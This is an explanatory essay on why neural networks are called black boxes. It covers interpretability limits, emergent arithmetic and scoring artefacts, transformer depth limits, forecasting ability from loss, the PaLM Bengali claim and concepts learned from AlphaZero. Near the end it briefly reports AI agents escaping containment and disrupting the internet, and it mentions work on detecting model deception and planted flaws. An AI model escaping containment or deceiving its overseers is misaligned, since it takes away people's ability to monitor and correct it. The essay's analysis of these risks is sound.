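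Ahmed then moved the vehicle classes to different output positions. Claude found the group in its new place but still named the classes as if they were in their usual order, and it misidentified all nine of the pairs it interpreted. It also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.6% accuracy for one that recognised animals, and labelled the output for trees "frog". In these cases it had found real structure in the weights but interpreted it from memory.

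Most of these tests were single runs, and following 125,000 weights through a network in one reply may be impossible without a calculator. Ahmed did not test editing, and his results do not contradict those of Takehi and colleagues. An edit can also work without anyone understanding the weights, if the model finds it by trying many changes. Vigouroux and Sharkey, however, said beforehand which pieces they would exchange to swap the np and pd completions, and what should happen.

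### The distance to frontier models

Bushnaq and colleagues' model is about 500 times smaller than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the open-weight model whose neurons Tigges and colleagues studied. Vigouroux and Sharkey estimate that decomposing a frontier model would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude, and they call even their 12-layer model tiny. Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 matrices in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, into 442,368 pieces, but in Qwen-3-8B they decomposed only one matrix out of about 250. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that sparsely trained models are also still difficult to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

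More computing power would address only part of this. The four-layer model has about one piece in use for every 2,800 decomposed parameters. If that ratio held for larger models, which nobody has tested, a model with 35 billion parameters would have over 12 million pieces. A list of pieces also does not explain how they interact. Bushnaq and colleagues' graphs show how strongly one piece influences another on a given prompt, but nobody can calculate the model's answer from the graph alone. The researchers did not try to explain all 150 pieces behind the word "her", and they hope to automate that work.

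## Arithmetic in language models: sudden abilities and the known limits of a network

Nobody can tell from a finished network's weights what the next, larger network will be able to do. Some people who call networks black boxes mean that unplanned abilities can appear even though developers choose the size, design and training text. Multi-digit arithmetic is a good way to examine that claim because every question has one right answer and mathematicians know how much computation a sum requires.

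### The 2022 finding

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) was a family of eight language models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They were trained to predict ordinary text, not specifically to do arithmetic. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) compared models of different sizes on three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Each prompt contained two solved examples followed by a new question. GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, but at 13 billion the score rose well above zero. In Google's LaMDA family, the rise came at 68 billion.

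Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend from the smaller models, and they plotted eight examples from five model families. Researchers already knew that loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text, falls smoothly as models grow. But arithmetic had apparently appeared all at once, and people worried that a dangerous ability might appear in a larger model in the same way.

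### How a score can hide steady progress

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. The arithmetic test gave credit only for a completely correct answer. If a model has a 0.90 probability of getting each digit right, and its errors are independent, its probability of getting all ten digits of an answer right is 0.90¹⁰, or 0.35. Raising the probability for each digit by 9 percentage points, to 0.99, raises the probability for the whole answer by about 55 points, to 0.90.

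The same thing can happen over a range of model sizes. Suppose the loss per digit starts at 0.8 and halves each time the model becomes ten times larger:

| Relative size | Loss per digit | Probability that one digit is right | Probability that all ten are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
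| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

If the two smallest models answered 20 questions each, both would most likely get every question wrong, and the larger models' successes would seem sudden.

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the GPT-3 models' sums by counting how many changes each wrong answer needed to be correct, and the improvement became gradual. With more test questions, they also found that the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under just two kinds of scoring, exact match and multiple choice. They also produced apparent emergent abilities in small image networks by choosing a strict enough score.

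GPT-3's results on longer sums suggest that the simple formula, which assumes the same accuracy per digit at every length, is incomplete. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reported that the largest model got about 80% of three-digit additions right, 25% of four-digit ones and 9% of five-digit ones. Under the formula, 80% on three-digit sums would imply about 75% on four-digit sums. The model was evidently less accurate per digit on longer sums, a real weakness that all-or-nothing scoring exaggerated. The cause may be carrying, or the fact that GPT-3's tokens often contain several digits.

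People who need a sum usually need all ten digits, so the jump in useful answers is real whatever causes it. The reanalysis matters more for forecasting, because a developer who had tracked the probabilities of individual digits could have predicted the jump. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes a similar forecast of the model's results on a set of programming problems, made by extrapolating the logarithm of the pass rate from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power.

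### Jumps that survive a smoother score

*From Approximation to Emergence* says to check first whether a claimed emergent jump in ability depends on the scoring. It considers the claim stronger if the jump also persists when the prompt and the choice of test cases change, and if someone can identify a mechanism behind it. Several papers have found jumps that pass at least the scoring check.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested models at many points during training, using multiple-choice exam questions in English (MMLU) and Chinese (C-Eval). They measured accuracy, the probability each model gave to the right option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² =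 0.75. All three measures improved only after the training loss fell below a certain level.

Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining an emergent ability by loss instead of size, as one that appears only in models with lower loss. This makes models of different sizes easier to compare, but it doesn't predict when an ability will appear, because nobody knows the required loss until some model has reached it. A multiple-choice exam also tests several things at once. If a model suddenly learned to match an answer to its letter, its score could rise in every subject without any new knowledge of history or chemistry.

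*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also disputes the 2023 reanalysis, pointing to tasks that still show a jump under continuous scoring, including modular arithmetic and some kinds of translation. It also criticises Schaeffer and colleagues' test for jumps, which in effect divided the total improvement by the median step from one model size to the next. Suppose four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total improvement is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the result is 8.5, which is below their threshold for emergence even though most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

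*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained the same kind of model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. It then tested the networks on additions longer than those in training. The results fell into separate clusters, with some networks learning to handle longer sums and others failing. To rule out exact-match scoring as the cause, the paper replaced it with the loss on whichever token the network predicted worst. The clusters remained even though this measure changes continuously.

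The paper argues that the chance of a successful run can rise gradually with network size even when each run either succeeds or fails. Suppose that 10% of small networks learn the method, 50% of medium ones and 90% of large ones. A company that trains only one network of each size will probably see an abrupt change at some size, and luck will partly determine which. Someone who knew a network's size, design and training data could then forecast only the odds that it would learn the method.

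Jumps also occur while a single network is training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shifted together in small models. In grokking, another example, Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit had been forming gradually for thousands of passes before the test score improved. So a jump that is not a scoring effect may still have a gradual cause, though finding it may require knowing the mechanism in advance.

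Other critics think that many "abilities" result from a single one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses the role of in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. Two solved additions, for example, show a model both how to add and what kind of answer to give. If models become better at using examples, scores on many unrelated tests could rise together. That would be less mysterious than many separate abilities appearing at once, but the rise would be no easier to predict.

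### What a suitable network could do, and what it can store

In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, proved versions of the universal approximation theorem, the best-known theorem about neural networks. It implies that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a limited range of inputs as closely as desired. People sometimes hope to calculate what a network can never do from its known size and design, but this theorem doesn't help because it concerns what networks can do.

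For a function of one input, two units that switch on at slightly different points can combine to form a block, with a value of 1 between those points and 0 elsewhere. A network can approximate a curve by adding many such blocks, each scaled to the right height. If the curve's slope stays between -1 and 1, five blocks are enough to approximate it to within 0.1 for inputs from 0 to 1.

The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist if the network is large enough. Two ten-digit numbers contain 20 digits, which allow 10²⁰ combinations, and a network with a separate block for each combination would satisfy the theorem, as would a far smaller network that adds column by column. The theorem cannot be used to predict which one training will find, if it finds either. In the repeated addition experiments, the successful runs proved that suitable weights existed for that kind of network, but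 the other runs failed to find them.

Memory sets a more practical limit. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much the models could retain. They estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter for the one family of models and training methods they used. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could store roughly 450 megabytes. The file size sets a firmer limit, since a billion parameters stored at 16 bits each cannot hold more than two gigabytes.

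This limit helps show whether a model could have memorised its sums. There are a million pairs of numbers from 0 to 999. Each sum is one of 1,999 possible answers and takes about 11 bits to store, so a full table needs about 11 million bits, the capacity of about 3 million parameters. Even the smallest GPT-3 model had room for that table. For two ten-digit numbers, a table would need about 10²¹ parameters, many orders of magnitude more than any existing model has. A model that reliably answers randomly chosen ten-digit sums without outside help must therefore be using some method to calculate them.

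Schoolbook addition requires only a rule for what to write and what to carry for each pair of digits, with or without a carry from the previous column. These 200 cases can be stored in less than 1,000 bits. A limit on memory therefore rules out enormous tables of sums, but not the short procedures that can replace them. We can infer little from a model's size about how many sums it can do, and even less about abilities that, unlike addition, have no known shortest method.

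### A fixed number of steps

A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, so it performs the same number of successive steps to predict a token however hard the question is. It can do a great deal in parallel within each layer, but one layer's results are available only to later layers. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that, as a result, a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve in one pass only problems in a class called TC0.

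The class describes circuits made of simple gates. Some gates compute "and", "or" and "not", and others output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. A gate can have any number of inputs. A problem belongs to TC0 if such circuits can solve it for every input length while the number of layers stays the same and the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the length, such as its square or cube.

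Addition fits easily within the depth limit, although carrying seems to require working column by column. In 4,999,999,999 + 5,000,000,001, a carry from the last column travels to the front and turns the answer into 10,000,000,000. A carry reaches a column if some column to its right adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to exactly 9, and separate gates can check this condition for all columns at once. Multiplication is also in TC0, with the help of the voting gates. So the depth limit does not explain why early language models were bad at long sums. A large enough transformer could do them in a single pass with the right weights, but training had not produced those weights.

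Keeping track of a long sequence of changes may be harder. An example is working out where each of five numbered cups ends up after a list of shuffles. The networks studied by Wu and colleagues combined only two rearrangements, which is easy. For lists of any length, David Barrington's work in the 1980s implies that the problem is among the hardest in a class called NC1, in which the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input length. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the problem for lists of every length in one pass.

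That "if" is an unproved conjecture. When Merrill and Sabharwal published their result, nobody had shown that TC0 and NC1 are different, though most specialists expected it. A similar conjecture underlies the claim that a model cannot always determine in one pass whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets. A proof that the relevant classes are equal would remove these limits. Other limits don't depend on a conjecture. Every problem in the version of TC0 that Merrill and Sabharwal used can be solved with very little memory, and some problems provably need more, such as deciding who can force a win from any position in the board game Hex, on boards of every size.

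Even the proven limits concern inputs that can grow indefinitely, so they are less restrictive in practice than they sound. A network can combine shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 shuffles, and 20 are enough for over a million. A transformer with enough layers for 20 rounds would therefore handle any list a person is likely to type, although the theorem about lists of every length would still be true.

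The limits on memory and depth rule out some huge tables and some very long computations, but they leave an enormous number of possible programs. A memory of 3.6 billion bits has 2 to the power of 3.6 billion possible states, a number with more than a billion digits. Many of those states would make a useless model, and some would make a model with abilities nobody has thought to test. Knowing a network's size and design is therefore not enough to predict which program training will produce.

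### Writing the steps down

A language model can get around the depth limit by writing intermediate steps. Each token it writes takes another full pass through the layers, and later passes can read what earlier ones wrote. In the cup problem, the model can write down the arrangement after each shuffle, so each pass has to handle only one change. The number of successive steps then grows with the length of the answer, while the weights stay the same.

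*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) proves that suitable transformers can keep track of any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the cup problem, if the number of written steps is proportional to the length of the input. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input length, they can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time with the same kind of limit, which includes most of what people call practical computation. As with universal approximation, the theorem establishes that suitable weights exist but leaves open whether training finds them.

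The order in which a model writes the digits of a sum can affect how easily it learns addition. A model that writes from left to right has to account for every carry before it writes the first digit. If it writes the last digit first, as people do on paper, each digit depends only on one column and the previous carry. Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, found that small models learned addition from fewer examples when the answers in the training data were reversed.

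A model that can also write and run a one-line program only has to copy the two numbers correctly, and the computer does the addition. A transformer that cannot perform some computation in a single pass may therefore manage it in a product that lets it write thousands of tokens and run programs. Any claim about what a network with known weights cannot do has to specify how long it may reason and which tools it may use. Developers can change both after training ends, and a limit calculated from the weights alone will not reflect the change.

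### Predictable loss, less predictable skills

Developers can forecast a model's loss much better than its individual skills. Scaling laws, which researchers fit to the results of smaller training runs, relate loss to the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing power. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes attempts to extend these laws to particular tasks as substantially noisier and less reliable. One remedy is to predict the loss from the computing power, then the task score from the loss. Task predictions have succeeded in narrower settings. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) reports accurate predictions for versions of two Llama-2 models, based on the training computation and the amount of text in the prompt.

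Inferring a model's skill from its loss is hard partly because loss depends on confidence as well as correctness. Suppose one model gives the right digit a probability of 0.55 at each of ten positions. Its average loss is 0.60, but if it always writes the most likely digit, it gets the sum right. Another model gives the right digit a probability of 0.99 at nine positions but only 0.10 at the tenth, where it gives a wrong digit a higher probability. Its average loss is lower, at 0.24, but it gets the sum wrong. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that choosing the model with the lower loss does not always select the more accurate one.

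In November 2026, OpenAI published an unusually long record of this measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most modern AI methods use intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. The figures give the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code kept out of training. Log-perplexity is another name for the familiar loss, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

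Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The supposedly predictable loss departed from its trend in early 2026. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. A fall of 0.022 raises the typical probability of the correct token by about 2%, and a fall of 0.156 raises it by about 17%.

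That does not refute the scaling laws, because they relate loss to what goes into training, whereas METR's lines relate it to dates. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and spare computing power within a few months. This explanation is plausible and requires no sudden change in how networks learn. Plotting the same figures against training computation, as Raschka wanted, would help to test it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the curve was a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of code was small.

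Models have also become much more capable with little change in loss, as Mowshowitz observes of OpenAI's models over the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for results such as correct solutions. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response from Anthropic, agrees that loss can help to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that loss does not depend on this later stage.

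Ivanov tried to measure this separate contribution in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He estimated that, at a fixed loss, open-weight reasoning models improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models did, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. He doesn't know whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' models. If it does, a perfect forecast of loss would still miss about half of the progress.

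Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR's researchers about the opposite puzzle, why loss began to fall faster in 2026 while two broad measures of capability stayed closer to trend. They suggest that models differ in how well they use several output tokens. Loss measures the prediction of one token at a time, but a model solving a problem may have to write thousands of tokens that work together.

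### From under 1% to 70.3%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so an AI agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, it reported that the leading models scored under 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, a figure Mowshowitz quotes from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

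At the rate METR calculated, OpenAI's loss would have fallen by only about 0.1 in those eight months, and nobody could have predicted the rise on ARC-AGI-3 from that number. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. The remark is sweeping, but nothing on OpenAI's curve would have let anyone make that prediction.

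The scoring effect may still account for some of the rise. If winning a game required 50 correct decisions in a row, a model that made each one correctly 90% of the time would win 0.5% of games, and one that managed 99% would win 61%. The real games allow some mistakes and also score efficiency, so this calculation shows only that a modest improvement in each decision could raise the score a great deal.

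GPT-6 Astra's results also depended heavily on what the model could carry over from one step to the next. In the standard setup, it kept only the notes it had chosen to write. A second setup, adapted to OpenAI's models, preserved its internal reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize tested several levels of reasoning effort in each:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
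| --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

All eight scores came from the same model. At medium effort, preserving its earlier reasoning raised the score by almost 60 percentage points, so predicting the score would have required knowing how ARC Prize would run the model, as well as its size, design and loss.

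## The chatbot said to have taught itself Bengali: opacity and unexpected superintelligence

On April 16, 2023, the CBS programme "60 Minutes" said that some AI systems were teaching themselves skills nobody had expected. Its example was a Google program that had adapted to Bengali, "which it was not trained to know". Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript* shows that the correspondent, Scott Pelley, made this claim in his narration. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, then said that after very little prompting in Bengali, the program "can now translate all of Bengali". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke next and said that people in the field call an aspect of this a "black box", because they can't quite tell why a model said something or got it wrong.

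Pichai used the phrase "black box" when talking about explaining a model's answers. But he used it right after a story about a program that had supposedly taught itself a language, so it suggested that the machine had abilities beyond its makers' understanding. The linguist Emily Bender complained at the time that "emergent properties" had become the respectable way to say "artificial general intelligence". According to AIwire (2023), she also called the phrase "all of Bengali" disingenuous and asked how anyone could test it.

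### What PaLM had read

Many people took the program to be Google's chatbot, Bard, but CBS told The Daily Beast that it was PaLM, a language model whose technology Google later built into Bard. Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's paper on PaLM listed Bengali in the training data. The Daily Beast puts the amount at roughly 194 million tokens. PaLM's training data totaled 780 billion tokens, so this matches the 0.026% share given by BuzzFeed News if that share excludes the 5% of the data that was computer code.

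That share is small, but the whole collection is so large that PaLM was exposed to a substantial amount of Bengali in training. If a Bengali word takes about three tokens, the training data had some 65 million words of Bengali, about as many as 650 long novels.

Google spokesman Jason Post told BuzzFeed News that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. He said that PaLM had learned to continue text in many languages, but that Google had not trained it to translate or answer questions and it had acquired those abilities on its own. His account is much easier to defend than the broadcast's claim. Pichai had gone further in 2022, when he told Google's developer conference that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English".

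A month after the broadcast, three Google researchers showed that PaLM had been trained on Bengali text. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched PaLM's training data for sentences that appeared in the same document as their translations, and found more than 30 million pairs across 44 languages, including 43,046 in Bengali and English. A program matched the pairs, so some are probably wrong, but there are far too many for Pichai's statement to be true.

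They also measured how well PaLM translated 1,012 sentences from English into Bengali. The score, out of 100, reflects how many short runs of characters the output shares with a human translation:

| Prompt | Score | Share of output in Bengali |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both languages named in English, no examples | 27.8 | 66.5% |
| Each language named in its own script, no examples | 43.5 | 99.5% |
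| Both languages named in English, five examples | 47.2 | 100% |

With the simplest prompt, a third of the output was not in Bengali. Writing the language's name in Bengali fixed this and gave about four-fifths of the improvement that five solved examples gave. Manyika was right that a little prompting made a big difference, but most of that difference came from making clear which language to write. The prompt brought out an ability the model had already acquired in training.

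It is harder to say how much of the ability came from the accidental translations. Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the documents that contained them, which made up 0.5% of the data. They tested the models on translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, using a different score and five examples in the prompt. Without those documents, the score fell from 14.8 to 8.9 for a model with 1 billion parameters, but only from 30.4 to 27.4 for one with 8 billion. PaLM has 540 billion parameters, so it may have depended on translations even less. This supports Google's more careful claim that a large model can learn to translate mostly from text that isn't a translation of anything.

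Another of their experiments comes close to testing the broadcast's version. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on data from which they had removed nearly all non-English text. The model could still translate into English from some languages, but only ones written in the Latin alphabet. Briakou and colleagues think that their filter missed some foreign text, and that the shared script helped the model make use of English. Bengali uses a different script. PaLM needed surprisingly little Bengali and little deliberate teaching to learn the language, but the claim that it had learned Bengali without seeing any was false.

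The story was wrong about PaLM's training data, which Google had already described in a published table, so Mitchell could correct it without examining the model's weights.

### From "nobody understands it" to "it may be superintelligent"

The broadcast left viewers to draw a conclusion that people often draw from the phrase "black box". Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Nobody understands what the weights of a large network compute.
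2. If nobody understands the weights, nobody knows what the network can do.
3. If nobody knows what the network can do, it may turn out to be superintelligent, meaning far better than people at nearly every intellectual task.

The statement about the weights is close to true for the largest models, though less so than in 2023. Researchers now have tested descriptions of many neurons, but they can rarely explain how thousands of neurons together produce an answer.

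Being unable to read a network's weights doesn't prevent people from learning its abilities, because they can test it by giving it tasks. Briakou and colleagues measured PaLM's Bengali this way. In their table, PaLM scores 27.8 with the plainest prompt, and anyone who had tried only that prompt would have concluded that its Bengali was poor. Testing is therefore much better at showing that an ability is present than that it is absent, because a bad result may only mean that the tester asked in the wrong way.

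The last step assumes that a system nobody can read is more likely to be powerful. Four systems show that the two properties can come apart:

| System | Can people read how it works? | How strong is it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sum network for exclusive-or | Yes | It answers four possible questions |
| NETtalk | Only in small part | It pronounces English worse than most literate adults |
| Deep Blue, a classical chess program | Yes, its programmers wrote the rules | It beat the world champion in 1997 |
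| AlphaZero, a neural network that plays chess | Only in small part | It plays better than any person |

Deep Blue also shows that reading a system may not reveal how strong it is. A classical chess program looks several moves ahead, scores each resulting position using rules that people wrote, and picks the move that leads to the best score if the opponent replies as well as possible. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) attributes the superhuman strength of early engines to computing capacity, which let them examine vastly more variations than a person could. The same program would play much worse on a computer a thousand times slower, though its code would be just as readable, so the practical way to find out how well it plays is to play against it.

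If a network's opacity were a reason to suspect unknown strengths, it would be an equally good reason to suspect unknown weaknesses. Pomerleau found one such weakness when his self-driving network reached a bridge.

Opacity and capability are probably related among today's models, and four examples can't show otherwise. Larger networks tend to be both more capable and harder to read. But size accounts for both, and developers know a model's size before they train it. Once someone has considered a model's size, training and test results, its unreadable weights add very little reason to expect greater capability.

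AlphaZero is the example that most resembles the popular fear, but DeepMind built it to become strong at chess. DeepMind gave it the rules and had it play against itself tens of millions of times. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told "60 Minutes" that it would start the morning playing at random, beat him by lunchtime and be stronger than the world champion by evening. Its designers could not have listed what it had learned, but they could measure how well it played.

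### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

An unreadable network can still contain knowledge that people lack. AlphaZero plays chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. In 2022, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although AlphaZero was not trained on human games. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that were not in human chess, then tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

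They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations, much as the researchers who studied Claude did with features. They searched for such directions as follows:

1. Choose positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the choice favours things that AlphaZero learned near the end of its training.
2. Compare the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in each position with lines that it rejected. Find a direction on which the preferred line scores higher at every step, and which uses as few neurons as possible.
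3. Test whether the concept can be taught. Train an earlier version of AlphaZero on example positions, then see whether it chooses the same moves as the finished version in new ones. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. Remove concepts that human games already contain. The researchers kept a direction only if they could rebuild it better from the activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of what was left.

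Suppose the network had only two neurons, with activations of (3, 1) and then (4, 2) along the preferred line, and (1, 1) and then (2, 3) along a rejected one. The direction (1, 0), which uses only the first neuron, qualifies because it gives 3 and 4 for the preferred line and 1 and 2 for the rejected one. The direction (0, 1), which uses only the second, fails because it gives 1 and 2 for the preferred line and 1 and 3 for the rejected one. The real search used layers with 16,384 neurons, and about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed all the filters.

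The four grandmasters in the study were all current or former world champions. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved these without help, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

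| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square in the centre. AlphaZero moved it further forward, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The apparently wasted move drew Black's pawn forward, which left the king slightly exposed. Several moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade that players normally avoid. This sacrifice leaves White better off if the pawn has moved, but loses if it is still on its original square.

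Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but AlphaZero combined them in a new way. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for this concept have in common, and that their own descriptions may miss some of it. The concept is explicit in that they can point to a direction in the network and produce examples of it, but they cannot yet state it as a rule.

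The grandmasters may also have improved simply because studying AlphaZero's lines encouraged them to look for stranger moves. When the researchers taught earlier versions of AlphaZero, they checked for this by training some of them on random positions from its games, and those versions learned much less. They had no such comparison for the grandmasters. The researchers point out that top players look for strange moves anyway. Still, the study had only four participants and its puzzles varied in difficulty, so it is best taken as a proof of concept.

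Other chess networks may be harder to learn from. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. They call the deeper representations "alien", though layers close to the output may just have dropped information that they no longer need for choosing a move.

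Fields other than chess may have nothing like a puzzle to teach with. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports the physicist Mario Krenn's worry that computers will soon produce solutions in physics that physicists cannot understand. Krenn calls this a "dystopia of future science", though he thinks other tools might break the solutions into manageable pieces. In that future, people would know that the machine was better than they were but would have no explanation of how.

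### Systems that are grown

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more careful argument about opacity than the popular one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them. The engineers understand the training process but not the system it produces, so they cannot check its aims or abilities by reading its weights. Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to build superintelligence on purpose, not that it will appear because networks are opaque. Opacity matters to their argument because nobody could then tell what the superintelligence was trying to do.

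Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of those companies, agrees with part of this. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he writes that AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to Chris Olah. Because developers don't understand the mechanisms, they can't predict harmful behaviour well and so struggle to rule it out. Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that reliable tools for inspecting models might not be ready in time. Anthropic aimed to use interpretability to detect most problems in models by 2027. In one early trial, a team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools.

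Amodei also says that opacity makes it hard to prove that a danger exists. In April 2025 he knew of no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking by AI in real-world conditions, partly because nobody could observe a model thinking about either. He therefore treats the lack of understanding as a problem for both sides of the argument, which is fairer than counting it as evidence for one.

Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026) mentions revelations in the summer of 2026 that groups of AI agents from leading companies had escaped containment and disrupted parts of the public internet, often without the companies' knowledge. These incidents are evidence of what the agents could do and how badly the companies were monitoring them, which makes them a much better reason for concern than the fact that nobody can read the agents'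 weights.

It is less clear how much it would help to read the weights or activations. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Yudkowsky describes a demonstration that he applauded. A language model had wrongly answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The researchers found that its strongest activations were usually associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly. But they looked inside only after the model had made the mistake. In October 2026, after Cammarata published his essay on neurons, Yudkowsky doubted that labelling neurons with concepts would let anyone predict a model's thought.

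*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* makes a similar complaint, that researchers mostly explain a phenomenon after someone else has discovered it, as they did with grokking. The essay asks for counterexamples, and Gao and colleagues have since provided at least one by correctly predicting a mistake of their small model from one of its circuits. Nobody has predicted a major new ability in a large model this way. The essay argues that reading new research papers is a better way to learn what future systems will do than examining the insides of current models.

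Developers can narrow down what to expect from a model by testing it at many points during training and comparing it with smaller ones. A model that fails at simple programming, for example, is unlikely to be secretly redesigning itself. But OpenAI's loss figures did not indicate the 2026 rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores beforehand, and ordinary tests can miss an ability that appears only with a better prompt. Testing for deception is even harder. Amodei compares it to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may tell you something but is obviously unreliable.

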